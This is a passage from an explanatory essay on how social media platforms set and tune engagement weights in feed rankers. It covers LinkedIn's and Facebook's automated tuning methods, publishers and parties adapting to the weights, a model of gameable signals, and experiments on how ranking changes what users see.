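The first guess at a weight can come from an older version of the ranker, a view about which actions take more effort, or how often an action occurs, as with X's weight on reports. The engineer then A/B tests the new weight against the old one. Such a test typically runs for one or two weeks, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which describes industry practice based on a workshop with people from eight platforms and several universities. The team then compares the groups on measures such as clicks and posts viewed, and decides whether to launch.

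That decision is subordinate to other goals. A company may judge the team over six to twelve months by comparing users who got the new features with a holdout group that got none of them. The company as a whole pursues measures such as revenue and the number of daily users. A platform can therefore "maximize engagement" in its ranking formula but not in its company goals, or the reverse.

The gains are often tiny. *LiRank* (2024), a paper on LinkedIn's ranking models, reports that one improvement raised daily active users, counting only professionals, by 0.06%. Suppose half of all users visit on a given day, and the improvement raises that share to 50.03%. With n users in each test group, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5/n), so each group needs about 22 million users for the difference to be twice its standard error. Pooling several days and adjusting for people's earlier habits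 reduces that number, but no company has enough users to test every combination of weights, since even ten weights with three possible values each give 59,049 combinations.

The best value also changes over time. LinkedIn's engineers used a weight to balance clicks against likes, comments and shares. *Autotuning for Multi-Objective Optimization on LinkedIn's Feed Ranking* (KDnuggets, 2020) explains why they had to keep retuning it. A new model may be better at finding articles to click on than posts to discuss. Even retraining the same model can shift the best weight, because training involves randomness.

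### How LinkedIn automated the search

Agarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Online Parameter Selection for Web-based Ranking Problems*, describe a system that LinkedIn used to replace hand-tuning. It tracks three measures. Viral actions (VA) is the share of feed sessions in which a member likes, comments on or shares something. Engaged feed sessions (EFS) is the share of all sessions in which the member is active on the feed, and job applies (JA) is the share in which the member applies for a recommended job. With the weight on viral actions fixed at 1, an item's score is

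score = P(VA) + x₁ · P(EFS) + x₂ · P(JA)

The system has to find x₁ and x₂. LinkedIn wanted as many viral actions as possible without letting either of the other measures fall by more than 1%. The system turns this rule into one number for each pair of weights, roughly

U(x) = VA(x) + λ · (number of limits respected)

VA(x) is a fraction between 0 and 1. If λ is 2, for example, weights that respect both limits get between 4 and 5, while weights that break one get between 2 and 3. No gain in viral actions can then make up for breaking a limit. (The actual formula smooths the jump at each limit.)

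To predict U for weights it hasn't tried, the system uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar weights give similar results. For every pair of weights, the model estimates U and how uncertain that estimate is.

The search begins with ten rounds of weights spread over the whole range. The system then draws one curve at random from those that fit the results so far, finds the weights where it peaks, and tries them on members. This method, called Thompson sampling, often tries weights that have a good chance of being the best. The system recalculates the measures and updates the model every hour.

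Sometimes the system also picks weights at random from the whole range instead of using the model. *Adaptive Rate of Convergence of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Process Optimization* (2017), a theoretical paper motivated by the same kind of feed, warns that the search might otherwise settle on weights that are better than nearby ones but worse than others further away. In one run, the search seemed to be converging after 15 rounds, but then another random trial pointed to a different region. The result was stable by round 30.

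Agarwal and colleagues report that the weights the system found in 36 hours gave better trade-offs than the best weights that hand-tuning had produced in seven days. LinkedIn can count likes and job applications in 36 hours, but it can't learn in that time whether members will still be visiting in six months. The company gave priority to viral actions because it expected them to bring more sessions and revenue later, and the search relied on that expectation without testing it.

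### Facebook's simulator and its limits

In *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation*, Letham and Bakshy (2019) tuned 10 to 20 parameters in Facebook's News Feed at once. Live tests alone would have taken too long, so they added a simulator that replays recorded sessions with new weights and adds up the predicted actions. If a replayed session contains ten posts, each with a 3% predicted chance of a comment, the simulator counts 0.3 comments.

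The simulator tends to overestimate the effect of a change, probably because people have limited time and attention. A user who argues under one post may have no time left for the next. LinkedIn's engineers had also begun with a simulator and, as KDnuggets reports, found that it wasn't enough. Letham and Bakshy used theirs only to decide what to test on real users:

1. Test 20 sets of weights on users and 100 in the simulator.
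2. Fit a Gaussian process to both groups of results, so that the model learns how the simulator's results relate to the real ones.
3. Use the model to choose 30 promising sets, and run them in the simulator.
4. Update the model, choose the best 8 to 10, and test them on users.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then keep the best set from the tests on users.

In step 3, the model ranks candidates by their expected improvement. For a set of weights x, the improvement is

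I(x) = max(0, f(x) − f(best so far)) if x respects every limit, and 0 otherwise

where f is the measure that the team wants to raise. The model averages I(x) over its uncertainty about the results. A set with equal chances of gaining 1% and losing 1% has an expected improvement of 0.5%, so it beats a set that is certain to gain 0.3%. The possible loss doesn't count, because the team needn't launch a set that fails. The users in the test group still get the worse feed for a while, and Letham and Bakshy count it as an advantage of the simulator that it filters out many bad candidates first.

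In one search over 13 numbers with three limits, the team tested 160 sets of values in the simulator and 40 on users. Of the first 20 sets, most broke a limit and none of the others beat the existing hand-tuned weights. Later batches included significantly better sets.

The last batch gained more partly by moving closer to the limits. If a limit allows a 1% loss, tuning is therefore likely to use most of that 1% when doing so improves the main measure. If a team tunes the ranker ten times and measures the loss against the latest version each time, the permitted losses can compound to almost 10% (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904).

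### Two candidates and an uncounted harm

Suppose a team has narrowed its choice to two sets of weights, A and B. Both give a like a weight of 1, but A gives a comment a weight of 5 and B gives it 15. On the team's service, posts that mock one party's voters draw few likes but many comments, so B ranks them higher than A does.

The team tests each candidate on ten million users for two weeks, with these invented results:

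| | A | B | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who open the app on an average day | 60.00% | 60.06% | Success metric |
| Minutes per user per day | 31.0 | 31.1 | May not fall by more than 1% |
| Ad revenue per user per day | $0.20 | $0.20 | May not fall by more than 1% |
| Hostile posts as a share of posts shown | 2% | 3% | None, because nobody counts them |

With groups this large, the difference in daily use is unlikely to be due to chance, so the team launches B. A user who sees 100 posts a day now sees one more hostile post among them. If hostility quickly drove people away, daily use would have fallen and A would have won. But some people come back to argue, and others put up with it for two weeks.

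Nobody on the team has decided that hostile posts are acceptable. If the team starts to count them, it needs a number c for how many percentage points of daily use it would give up to avoid one percentage point of hostile posts. B's advantage over A is then

0.06 − c · 1

and the team should launch B only if c is below 0.06. Leaving hostility out of the decision gives the same result as setting c to zero. A limit on hostile posts would avoid the need for an exchange rate, but somebody would have to choose the limit.

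People still make this choice when tuning is automated. LinkedIn's system used data to find the weights x₁ and x₂, but people had already chosen viral actions, such as sharing a post, as the main measure and 1% as the acceptable loss on other measures. That rule allows a 0.9% loss in job applications in exchange for a 0.1% gain in viral actions. If LinkedIn had made job applications the main measure, the same search would probably have found different weights.

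Measuring a harm doesn't guarantee that it will affect the decision, either. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan describes a model that Facebook trained on survey answers to predict which posts were "bad for the world". The first version suppressed objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook launched a weaker version. Staff gave up some of the measured benefit to keep visits up, much as Zuckerberg had refused in April 2020 to accept a material loss of MSI.

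Narayanan thinks engineers leave decisions about which posts to favor to the data partly because they want to be neutral. He imagines one of them answering a proposal to favor work-related posts during office hours with "who are we to make that decision?" This reasoning assumes that if users want such posts, the algorithm will detect it, but it can detect only preferences that show up in its metrics. Meta insiders were harsher in documents shown at a 2026 trial, calling the algorithm "absolutely tuned to maximize engagement in a maximally principle-less way", according to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*.

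### Who set the goals for time spent

Teams usually get their success metrics from company goals. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) explains that many technology companies give each team an objective and a few measurable targets to reach within several quarters or a year, and may tie pay to those targets. An engineer whose bonus depends on daily use has a reason to choose candidate B even if she dislikes what it shows people.

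Trials over whether social media companies made their products addictive have revealed some of these goals. In a deposition that jurors in New Mexico watched in March 2026, Zuckerberg conceded that he had initially set goals for employees to increase the time teenagers spent on the company's platform. He said that time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals" and that the company had focused on other metrics starting sometime in 2017, according to WSOC-TV's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg says in deposition that he resisted censoring platforms*. Block and Sulkin (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's Courtroom Reckoning*, report that Mosseri, who now runs Instagram, once set a company goal for the total time teenagers spent on the app.

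In Los Angeles, the plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed Zuckerberg documents about increasing the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, whose minimum age is 13. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg as saying he didn't remember the context of an email from more than ten years ago.

Zuckerberg's date of 2017 fits Facebook's adoption of MSI that November, but Lanier also had a 2022 document listing "milestones" for Instagram, with average daily use growing from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg had told Congress that he didn't give the Instagram team goals for increasing time spent. Fortune (2026) reports that he told Lanier the company had previously had such goals. He denied that the milestones were goals, telling the court, "If we do good work, this is something we expect to see" (KQ2). According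 to the Daily Journal, he called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable.

The quoted figures show that Meta was still planning around time spent five years after Zuckerberg says it had turned to other metrics. They don't show whether the milestones were only forecasts or also worked as goals. That depends on what happened to teams that missed them and to changes that lowered time spent.

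YouTube's Goodrow testified in the same trial that "YouTube is not designed to maximize time" but to give people the most value. Jurors saw company documents that treated viewer engagement as a priority for performance, and Lanier noted that Goodrow's pay had risen with the share price, according to Japan Today's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026). Goodrow's statement is hard to apply to the years after he proposed "Watch time, and only watch time", though it may describe the current system.

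Lawyers chose these documents to help their case, and the executives had reasons to play them down. Still, both sides' evidence traces the goals to senior managers, well above the engineers who tuned the weights. More evidence may come from a case in which state attorneys general allege that Meta misled the public about risks to children. The trial began in August 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Meta heads to trial over alleged social media addiction, risks to children*).

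### What a two-week test misses

Some effects reverse after the test ends. Narayanan writes that Facebook found sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. In another Facebook experiment, some users got a ranker with fewer of the terms that lower the scores of low-quality posts, mainly clickbait and pages stuffed with ads. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than others, but Cunningham and colleagues report that they were less active after two years. A two-week test would probably have favored dropping the terms.

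Companies can run longer tests, but they have to wait for the results, and early ones may look like failure. Moehring and colleagues note that large platforms may run thousands or tens of thousands of experiments a year. Some also keep holdout groups for a year or more, which can reveal slow effects. But a holdout group receives none of the changes launched in that time, so comparing it with other users doesn't show which of a hundred new weights caused the harm.

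Running a test for longer doesn't reveal harm to people outside the test group. Suppose new weights lead users to write 50% more insulting comments, and a company tests them on 1% of users, whose contacts are spread evenly over the service. Users in and outside the test group then both receive 0.5% more insults, so the company finds no difference when it compares them. After a full launch, everyone receives 50% more. A/B tests assume that one user's treatment doesn't affect another user, and Narayanan argues that collective harms, such as damage to democracy, break this assumption completely. Testing a change on a whole country would capture more of the effect, but a company has few countries to compare.

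A test on few users reveals little about how publishers will respond to a new weight, as was true of Facebook's tests of MSI before its launch. If the weight would double a publisher's reach, a test on 1% of users raises the publisher's total reach by only about 1%, which the publisher may not notice.

An average can also hide harm to a few people. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an average change of 1% across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. More diet videos may matter little to most viewers but a great deal to someone with an eating disorder.

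### Does engagement predict retention and satisfaction?

These gaps would matter less if engagement reliably predicted whether people keep using a service and whether they are glad they did. The evidence that it predicts continued use is fairly strong. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that users with chronological feeds spent less time on the service and were less likely to keep using it, for months or years. In published experiments in 2020, chronological feeds reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users in Twitter's long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

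These experiments compare a simple feed with a company's complete ranker, which includes quality scores and many other terms, so they don't isolate the effect of predicted engagement. The published figures measure time spent and posts seen rather than retention, which means users choosing to come back. The evidence on retention is mostly what the platforms' staff reported.

Finding out which weights retain the most users is much harder. It would take many large, long experiments. Records of past behavior are plentiful but misleading, since people who write long comments may be keen users who would have stayed anyway. Workshop participants generally believed that actions involving more time, effort or intent, such as writing a long comment rather than a short one, were better signs of retention. They also believed that many quality scores increase retention when added to the ranker, even though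 higher-quality items often have lower predicted engagement. Some had found that adding predicted survey answers also increased retention, but there was no clear public evidence.

More engagement does not always mean more satisfaction. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to breaking the rules "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Most ranking changes also move overall satisfaction too little for a test to detect. A Facebook document called satisfaction measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". A team that launches whatever produces a clear gain will therefore respond to small changes in visits and overlook changes in satisfaction that might matter more.

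MSI was one of Facebook's largest changes, and even its effects were hard to detect. In a 2018 comparison with a holdout group, it raised the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after six months, although well-being was one of Zuckerberg's public reasons for the change. Yet many users told Facebook that summer that their feeds had got worse. Both findings could be right. If publishers responded to MSI with more provocative posts, the holdout group saw those posts too, so comparing the groups would not reveal the decline they shared.

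## How publishers and politicians adapt to weights

A weight affects which existing posts people see and can also affect what people post next. If a company raises the weight on comments, posts that draw comments reach more people. Publishers and political parties notice this in their own statistics and produce more posts of that kind, which changes the supply of posts available to rank.

Suppose that a party publishes ten posts a day, some explaining its policies and some attacking its opponents. With invented numbers, a higher comment weight might have these effects:

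| | Policy posts | Attacks | Views per policy post | Views per attack | Attacks' share of the party's views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old weight | 5 | 5 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| New weight, same posts | 5 | 5 | 5,000 | 30,000 | 86% |
| New weight, after the party adapts | 2 | 8 | 5,000 | 30,000 | 96% |

The new ranking alone triples the views of attacks, from 50,000 to 150,000 a day, and the party's response adds another 90,000. The party's total views also rise, from 100,000 to 250,000. But if every party publishes more attacks, they compete for the same places in people's feeds, and each may end up with about as many views as before. Even then, a party that went back to explaining its policies would lose views.

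Most of the evidence that publishers and politicians adapt to engagement weights comes from people who depended on Facebook for their audience. This evidence is stronger on whether they felt pressure than on how much they changed their posts.

### BuzzFeed's complaint

In the fall of 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that the most divisive content was going viral and that this gave publishers a reason to make more of it. Hagey and Horwitz report that his example was a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who criticized BuzzFeed or argued with each other about race. News videos and articles on self-care and animals were struggling. He blamed MSI, the points system Facebook had introduced that January.

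The point system makes his account plausible, because angry comments earned points too. If all 16,000 comments were long enough to count as significant and came from strangers, they would earn 16,000 × 30 × 0.3 = 144,000 points, the same as 144,000 likes from friends.

Peretti was an interested party, because BuzzFeed had built its business on posts that spread on Facebook and its traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018. But he used his own company's post as the bad example and admitted that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". The quoted parts of the email don't show how far BuzzFeed gave in to that pressure.

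Facebook's researchers found some support for the complaint in their own data. Metz describes a November 2018 memo reporting that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. A shocking story can draw both clicks and angry comments without the comments causing the clicks. But a publisher deciding what to write only needs to know that the two go together. The memo predicted that some publishers would "do the right thing" and that others would maximize profits at the expense of their audience's well-being.

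### Parties in Poland and Spain

In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported on what European political parties had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80% because of the 2018 change. Hagey and Horwitz write that the report also describes a severe fall in engagement with positive and policy posts, which left parties more reliant on attacks.

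The 80% figure is the party's own estimate, which Facebook's researchers passed on. Because the documents don't name the party, outsiders can't check the figure against its posts. A party that has chosen to attack its opponents also has a reason to blame an algorithm for those attacks.

Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, examined public data on Polish parties' posts. His results, described in a Washington Post report reprinted in Stars and Stripes (2021), support only part of the parties' account. After 2018, negative posts were more likely to get many shares, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. But Civic Platform, the main opposition party, seems to have turned more negative in 2015, after losing elections and well before MSI. The governing party, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018.

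The analysis supports the claim that Facebook's users rewarded negative posts more, but it doesn't show that the two largest parties responded the way the unnamed party said it had. It covers only official pages, however, and Batorski said much of the parties' fighting took place elsewhere. Law and Justice's main account, for instance, didn't carry the attacks on LGBT "ideology" that the party had made in its recent campaigns.

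Other Polish parties, on the left and far right, gave similar accounts. Anna Sikora, who handled social media for the left-wing party Razem, said that "Facebook wants blood." She said posts quoting an opponent's stupid statement reached many people, while other posts stayed within the party's own circle. Tomasz Grabarczyk of the far-right Confederation called the formula a "hate algorithm" but had no complaint, because his party was good at emotional messages. His account is useful because he had no poor results to excuse. A year after Facebook set the weight of the angry face to zero, he had noticed little difference. Polskie Radio cites a Facebook employee who said that extremist parties in various countries welcomed the way the new algorithm rewarded provocation.

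Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but that "you use what works". Hagey and Horwitz also cite research by the firm Constella Intelligence that found a 43% increase in insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics and society. The 15-month period it covers began after the clashes over Catalan separatism in the fall of 2017, before MSI, so the increase may have had little to do with Facebook's weights. Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints to Facebook, which makes a purely local explanation less likely, though parties everywhere have the same reason to blame Facebook.

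Politicians can also misjudge what a ranker is doing. Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's digital strategist in 2016, said Facebook's talk of a "healthy" feed was a pretext for reducing the spread of conservative videos. But Kevin Reuning and his co-authors found that total shares of posts by local Republican parties doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more often. They said Facebook's 2018 ranking change might have been responsible but that this was difficult to know, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. The results are evidence against a general suppression of Republican posts, but they don't settle what happened to Trump's videos.

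In a memo responding to the reporting, Facebook argued that polarization in the United States began rising decades before social media, and that it has fallen in some countries where people use social media heavily. This is a good argument against treating Facebook as the main cause of polarization, but it doesn't address the parties' narrower claim that a change in the weights made them campaign more negatively.

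### Engagement bait and wrong guesses

Engagement bait is a post designed mainly to collect likes, comments or shares by asking for or provoking them. Facebook's point system made this easy because, until late 2020, even a single-character comment was worth as much as 15 likes. If 1,000 followers typed one letter at a page's request, the page would collect 15,000 points before any multiplier for closeness. The leaked documents don't show how many pages used this loophole. Meta also has a rule against low-quality comments, including wordless ones and those with long passages of copied text, as its *Low quality comments* explains.

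Facebook demotes engagement bait and has a commercial reason to do so, since demoting low-quality posts tends to keep more users in the long run. But according to *Ranking by engagement*, demoting abuse or extremely partisan politics often makes people less likely to keep using a service, so a company that looks only at retention has less reason to reduce such content.

Producers can take advantage of the weights without knowing them. Facebook's internal analyses from 2019 found that troll farms ran a substantial share of its top pages and mainly reposted other people's content that had already drawn high engagement. Advertisers have done something similar with clicks. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan explains why people see ads with pictures of earwax or toenail fungus. So few people click on any ad that a disgusting one can succeed if one person in a thousand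 clicks out of curiosity, and the system doesn't count the people who leave the page in disgust.

Producers who don't know the formula can also guess wrong. After YouTube changed to watch time, some video makers lengthened their videos, and others shortened theirs so that viewers would watch a larger share. Neither tactic helped, according to YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. The post is good evidence that creators responded within months, but it is YouTube's summary of what they said, and YouTube wanted to discourage both tactics. It gives no figures on video length.

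The pressure is worse for honest publishers. *Ranking by engagement* imagines that each publisher has many possible headlines. An honest publisher picks the most engaging of the true ones, whereas a dishonest publisher picks the most engaging of them all, so the most engaging headlines are disproportionately false. Readers learn to be skeptical, but this doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that a reader gains s from clicking on a true headline, where s is how interesting it looks, and nothing from a false one. Dishonest publishers crowd into the most interesting levels until readers expect the same gain, κ, at each of them. At those levels, the share of headlines that are true is

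share true = κ / s

Headlines below a certain threshold of interest, κ, are all true. Half of those at twice κ are false, as are two-thirds of those at three times κ. Ranking by interest alone therefore puts the least reliable headlines first, even when readers correctly discount the interesting ones.

### Faithful, robust and noisy signals

Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, ask how a company should set weights if producers try to game them. Their model has one user and two producers, each with one item. The user would value one item more than the other on reflection. For each action, such as a click or a like, the ranker's prediction for an item is

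prediction = value + bias + noise + effort

Bias is how far the user's tendency to take the action departs from the item's value. Effort is what a producer does to get users to take the action more often without improving the item, such as writing a misleading headline. The ranker puts the item with the higher weighted sum first.

Three properties of an action matter for its weight:

- Value-faithfulness is how much higher the expected prediction is for the better item than for the worse one, before any effort. Likes are more faithful than clicks if people click on both good and bad items but mostly like the good ones.
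- Strategy-robustness is how costly it is for a producer to increase the action artificially.
- Noisiness is the variance of the prediction error, which arises because a model learns from limited data.

Users want the better of two items to come first. The best weights for them are proportional to each action's value-faithfulness (how well it separates the better item from the worse one) divided by its noisiness (how hard it is to predict). Prediction errors can put the items in the wrong order, so even the most faithful action shouldn't get the largest weight if it is very hard to predict.

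These weights stay the same when producers respond. The two producers gain equally from moving up the list and find manipulation equally difficult, so they make equal efforts that cancel out. Strategy-robustness therefore has no effect on users in the model.

Manipulation matters to producers because it takes effort without raising their average success. When two producers compete, one always comes first and the other second, so each makes the effort only to keep up with the other. The best weights for producers are therefore those that make manipulation least worthwhile. Strategy-robust actions take more effort to manipulate. Faithful actions widen the gap between the items, so a little effort is less likely to change the order. More noise can strengthen or weaken the incentive to manipulate, which is low both when luck decides almost everything and when there is so little noise that the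 order is already settled.

### Comments and saves

Suppose a ranker uses two actions, commenting on a post and saving it for later. Both have a value-faithfulness of 1 and a noise variance of 1, but inflating saves takes four times as much effort as inflating comments. The weights must add up to 1. The table shows the best pair of weights for each side, with effort measured on a scale where first place is worth 1.

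| Best weights for | Comment weight | Save weight | Chance that the better post ranks first | Effort on comments | Cost to each producer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 0.50 | 0.50 | 84% | 0.121 | 0.0091 |
| Producers | 0.15 | 0.85 | 79% | 0.035 | 0.0055 |

The gap between the two posts' expected scores is 1 in both rows. With equal weights, the errors in the two predictions partly cancel, and the difference in noise between the posts has a standard deviation of √(2 × (0.5² + 0.5²)) = 1. Relying mostly on saves reduces this cancellation and raises the standard deviation to 1.22, so users see the better post first less often. But producers also put about 70% less effort into comment bait and spend about 40% less overall.

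Users can even be better off with a large weight on comments, the easily gamed action. If people save posts so rarely that the variance for saves is 3, the best weights for users are 0.75 for comments and 0.25 for saves.

These results depend on effort canceling out, and the cases above suggest that it often doesn't. If the publisher of the worse post uses bait and the publisher of the better post refuses to, comments become a less reliable sign of which post is better. Suppose the bait cuts the gap in predicted comments from 1 to 0.5, with both variances at 1 again. The best weights for users are now one third for comments and two thirds for saves, which put the better post first 79% of the time, compared with 77% for equal weights. (A full calculation would also let the publisher use less bait as the comment weight falls.) Strategy-robustness therefore matters to users as well when some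 publishers are more willing than others to use bait.

The model also holds each item's value fixed. Milli and colleagues note that their result for users wouldn't hold if effort improved the items. The result may also fail if effort makes items worse, for example when a party replaces an explanation of its tax policy with an insult. If two parties did this, the user would see two insults even if their efforts canceled out.

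Users can adapt too. In a survey of 100 people who use recommendation platforms, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) found that 32 had deliberately engaged with something, or avoided doing so, to influence other people's feeds. Their paper, *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, shows mathematically that such campaigns can improve recommendations for people with minority tastes, whose preferences a ranker may otherwise fail to learn. But a like meant to influence other people's feeds is a less reliable sign of what the user wants to see.

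### A test on links shared on Facebook

Milli and colleagues applied their formula for users to a dataset of about 70 million links that people had shared publicly on Facebook. The dataset gives each link's views and reactions, broken down by age, gender and political leaning. They considered six reactions (like, love, haha, wow, sad and angry) and ranked links from 2017 that had at least 100,000 views in a month. These links accounted for about 90% of all link views.

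To approximate value, they assumed that a love reaction meant the user valued the link, and gave every other reaction a value equal to its correlation with love. They estimated noisiness by repeatedly resampling the data to see how much the predicted reaction rates varied. They then calculated weights from one month's data and used them to rank the next month's links. For comparison, they ranked the same links with weights based on value-faithfulness alone, and with Facebook's weights at the time, which were one for a like and five for every other reaction.

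The formula's weights produced more user value than either alternative. The top links also contained less misinformation, as judged by Facebook's outside fact-checkers, and came from websites that experts rated higher for qualities such as accuracy and transparency, although the formula hadn't used either measure. Milli and colleagues plot these improvements but don't state their size in the text.

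The weights based on faithfulness alone favored love and like, while the formula favored love and wow. Likes are far more common than wows, so the errors in predicting them are probably larger in absolute terms, which would lower the weight on likes. Some of the noise may also come from the random errors Facebook added to the counts to protect privacy, which had a standard deviation of 22 for likes and 10 for the other reactions. Facebook's engineers have the exact counts, so their best weights could be different.

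The gain in user value depends heavily on using love as the standard. People can love a heartwarming story that is false, or value a report on a war without reacting to it. Milli and colleagues call their approach illustrative and suggest a platform could use surveys instead. The results for misinformation and website quality are more convincing because they rely on outside judgments, although fact-checkers examine only some links.

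The test also leaves out comments and reshares, which earned the most points under MSI, and gives every user the same ranking. All the links had already become popular under Facebook's own ranker, so the test can't show which neglected links would have done well under different weights. It also can't show how people would have reacted to the new order, which would require an experiment on real feeds.

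Most importantly, publishers produced the links under the old weights. Milli and colleagues argue that weights which favor low-quality websites would probably encourage more low-quality articles, but they didn't observe any publisher responding. They consider strategy-robustness perhaps the hardest of the three properties to measure, because producers take time to adapt and learn tactics from each other. They suggest asking producers which actions are easy to game, which would mean relying on testimony from interested parties like Peretti.

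## What experiments show about weights and public discourse

Researchers have recorded or changed the feeds of real users to find out how people react to a different ranking. Their experiments provide much stronger evidence that ranking changes what people see than that it changes what they feel and believe. None has tested whether ranking changes how a society argues.

### What Twitter's ranker added to political feeds

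Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023, a few weeks before the company published its weights (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranker chose for each of 806 American users. For comparison, the researchers took the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, saying what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other side.

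The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings of the chronological tweets varied.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side | | +0.24 |
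| Reader's feelings about the other side | | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would mean that the average ranked tweet was angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Milli and her co-authors had expected the ranked tweets to make users happier and less angry, because companies test whether a ranker brings people back. Users instead reported more of every emotion in the survey, including happiness.

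Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they liked the political tweets selected by the ranker less than those in the chronological feed. Yet Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that people spend more time on the service with the ranked feed. At least for politics, time spent was therefore a poor measure of what users said they wanted.

The comparison feed contained only posts from accounts the user followed, so the extra anger doesn't simply reflect whom people chose to follow. The audit may understate the ranker's influence, because earlier rankings had already affected which accounts people followed and what those accounts posted. But the audit covers only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than the Twitter users in a national survey.

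Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each user from the same twenty or so tweets, choosing the ten that the user most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Hostility fell much further when the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without such attacks. They had few tweets to choose from, and Twitter's ranker had picked about half of them, so a company choosing from its whole inventory might get different results.

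### Less news and more activists

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recorded the first 100 posts that participants would have seen in each type of feed in the summer of 2023. They collected more than 268,000 posts per type:

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
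| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| With conservative political content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| With liberal political content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The ranker more than halved the share of posts from news organizations. It added more conservative than liberal content, although liberal posts were more common in both feeds. The average post in the ranked feed had about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed.

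These differences can't be traced to particular weights, because X's ranked feed also drew on accounts the user didn't follow and favored paying subscribers. Elon Musk's ownership can't fully explain the conservative tilt. Gauthier and his co-authors cite an earlier study, which found that Twitter's ranker already favored right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016.

### Facebook and Instagram without their rankers

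*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known test of whether ranking affects political attitudes. The researchers worked with Meta to give a random group of consenting users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election.

The feeds changed substantially. On both Facebook and Instagram, people with chronological feeds saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from politically moderate friends. So Facebook's ranker increased exposure to uncivil posts, as one might expect from the Twitter audit, but reduced exposure to untrustworthy sources. Its quality scores and demotions may have kept out some of the material that a chronological feed showed.

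Guess and his co-authors found no significant effect on affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other), polarization over issues, or political knowledge.

In a second experiment, researchers removed all reshared posts from the Facebook feeds of 23,000 users for three months (Princeton SPIA, 2023). According to *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), these users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on partisan news less often. They also knew less about the news by the end. Again, the researchers detected no effect on beliefs or opinions.

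The loss of knowledge suggests that blunt limits on reshares can block accurate reports along with rumors. But removing every reshared post is much more drastic than reducing the weight on a predicted reshare. Even with that weight at zero, a reshared post could still appear if the ranker predicted that the user would like it or comment on it.

### The emergency changes during the experiment

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Meta introduced 63 "break-glass" measures while the chronological experiment was running. These temporary emergency changes to the ranker were meant to reduce the spread of false claims of voter fraud. The published study didn't report them, although they altered the ranked feed used for comparison.

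Guess and his co-authors reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and his co-authors used separate data on views of news links to estimate how much of this difference was temporary. They found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% between November 3, 2020, and March 8, 2021.

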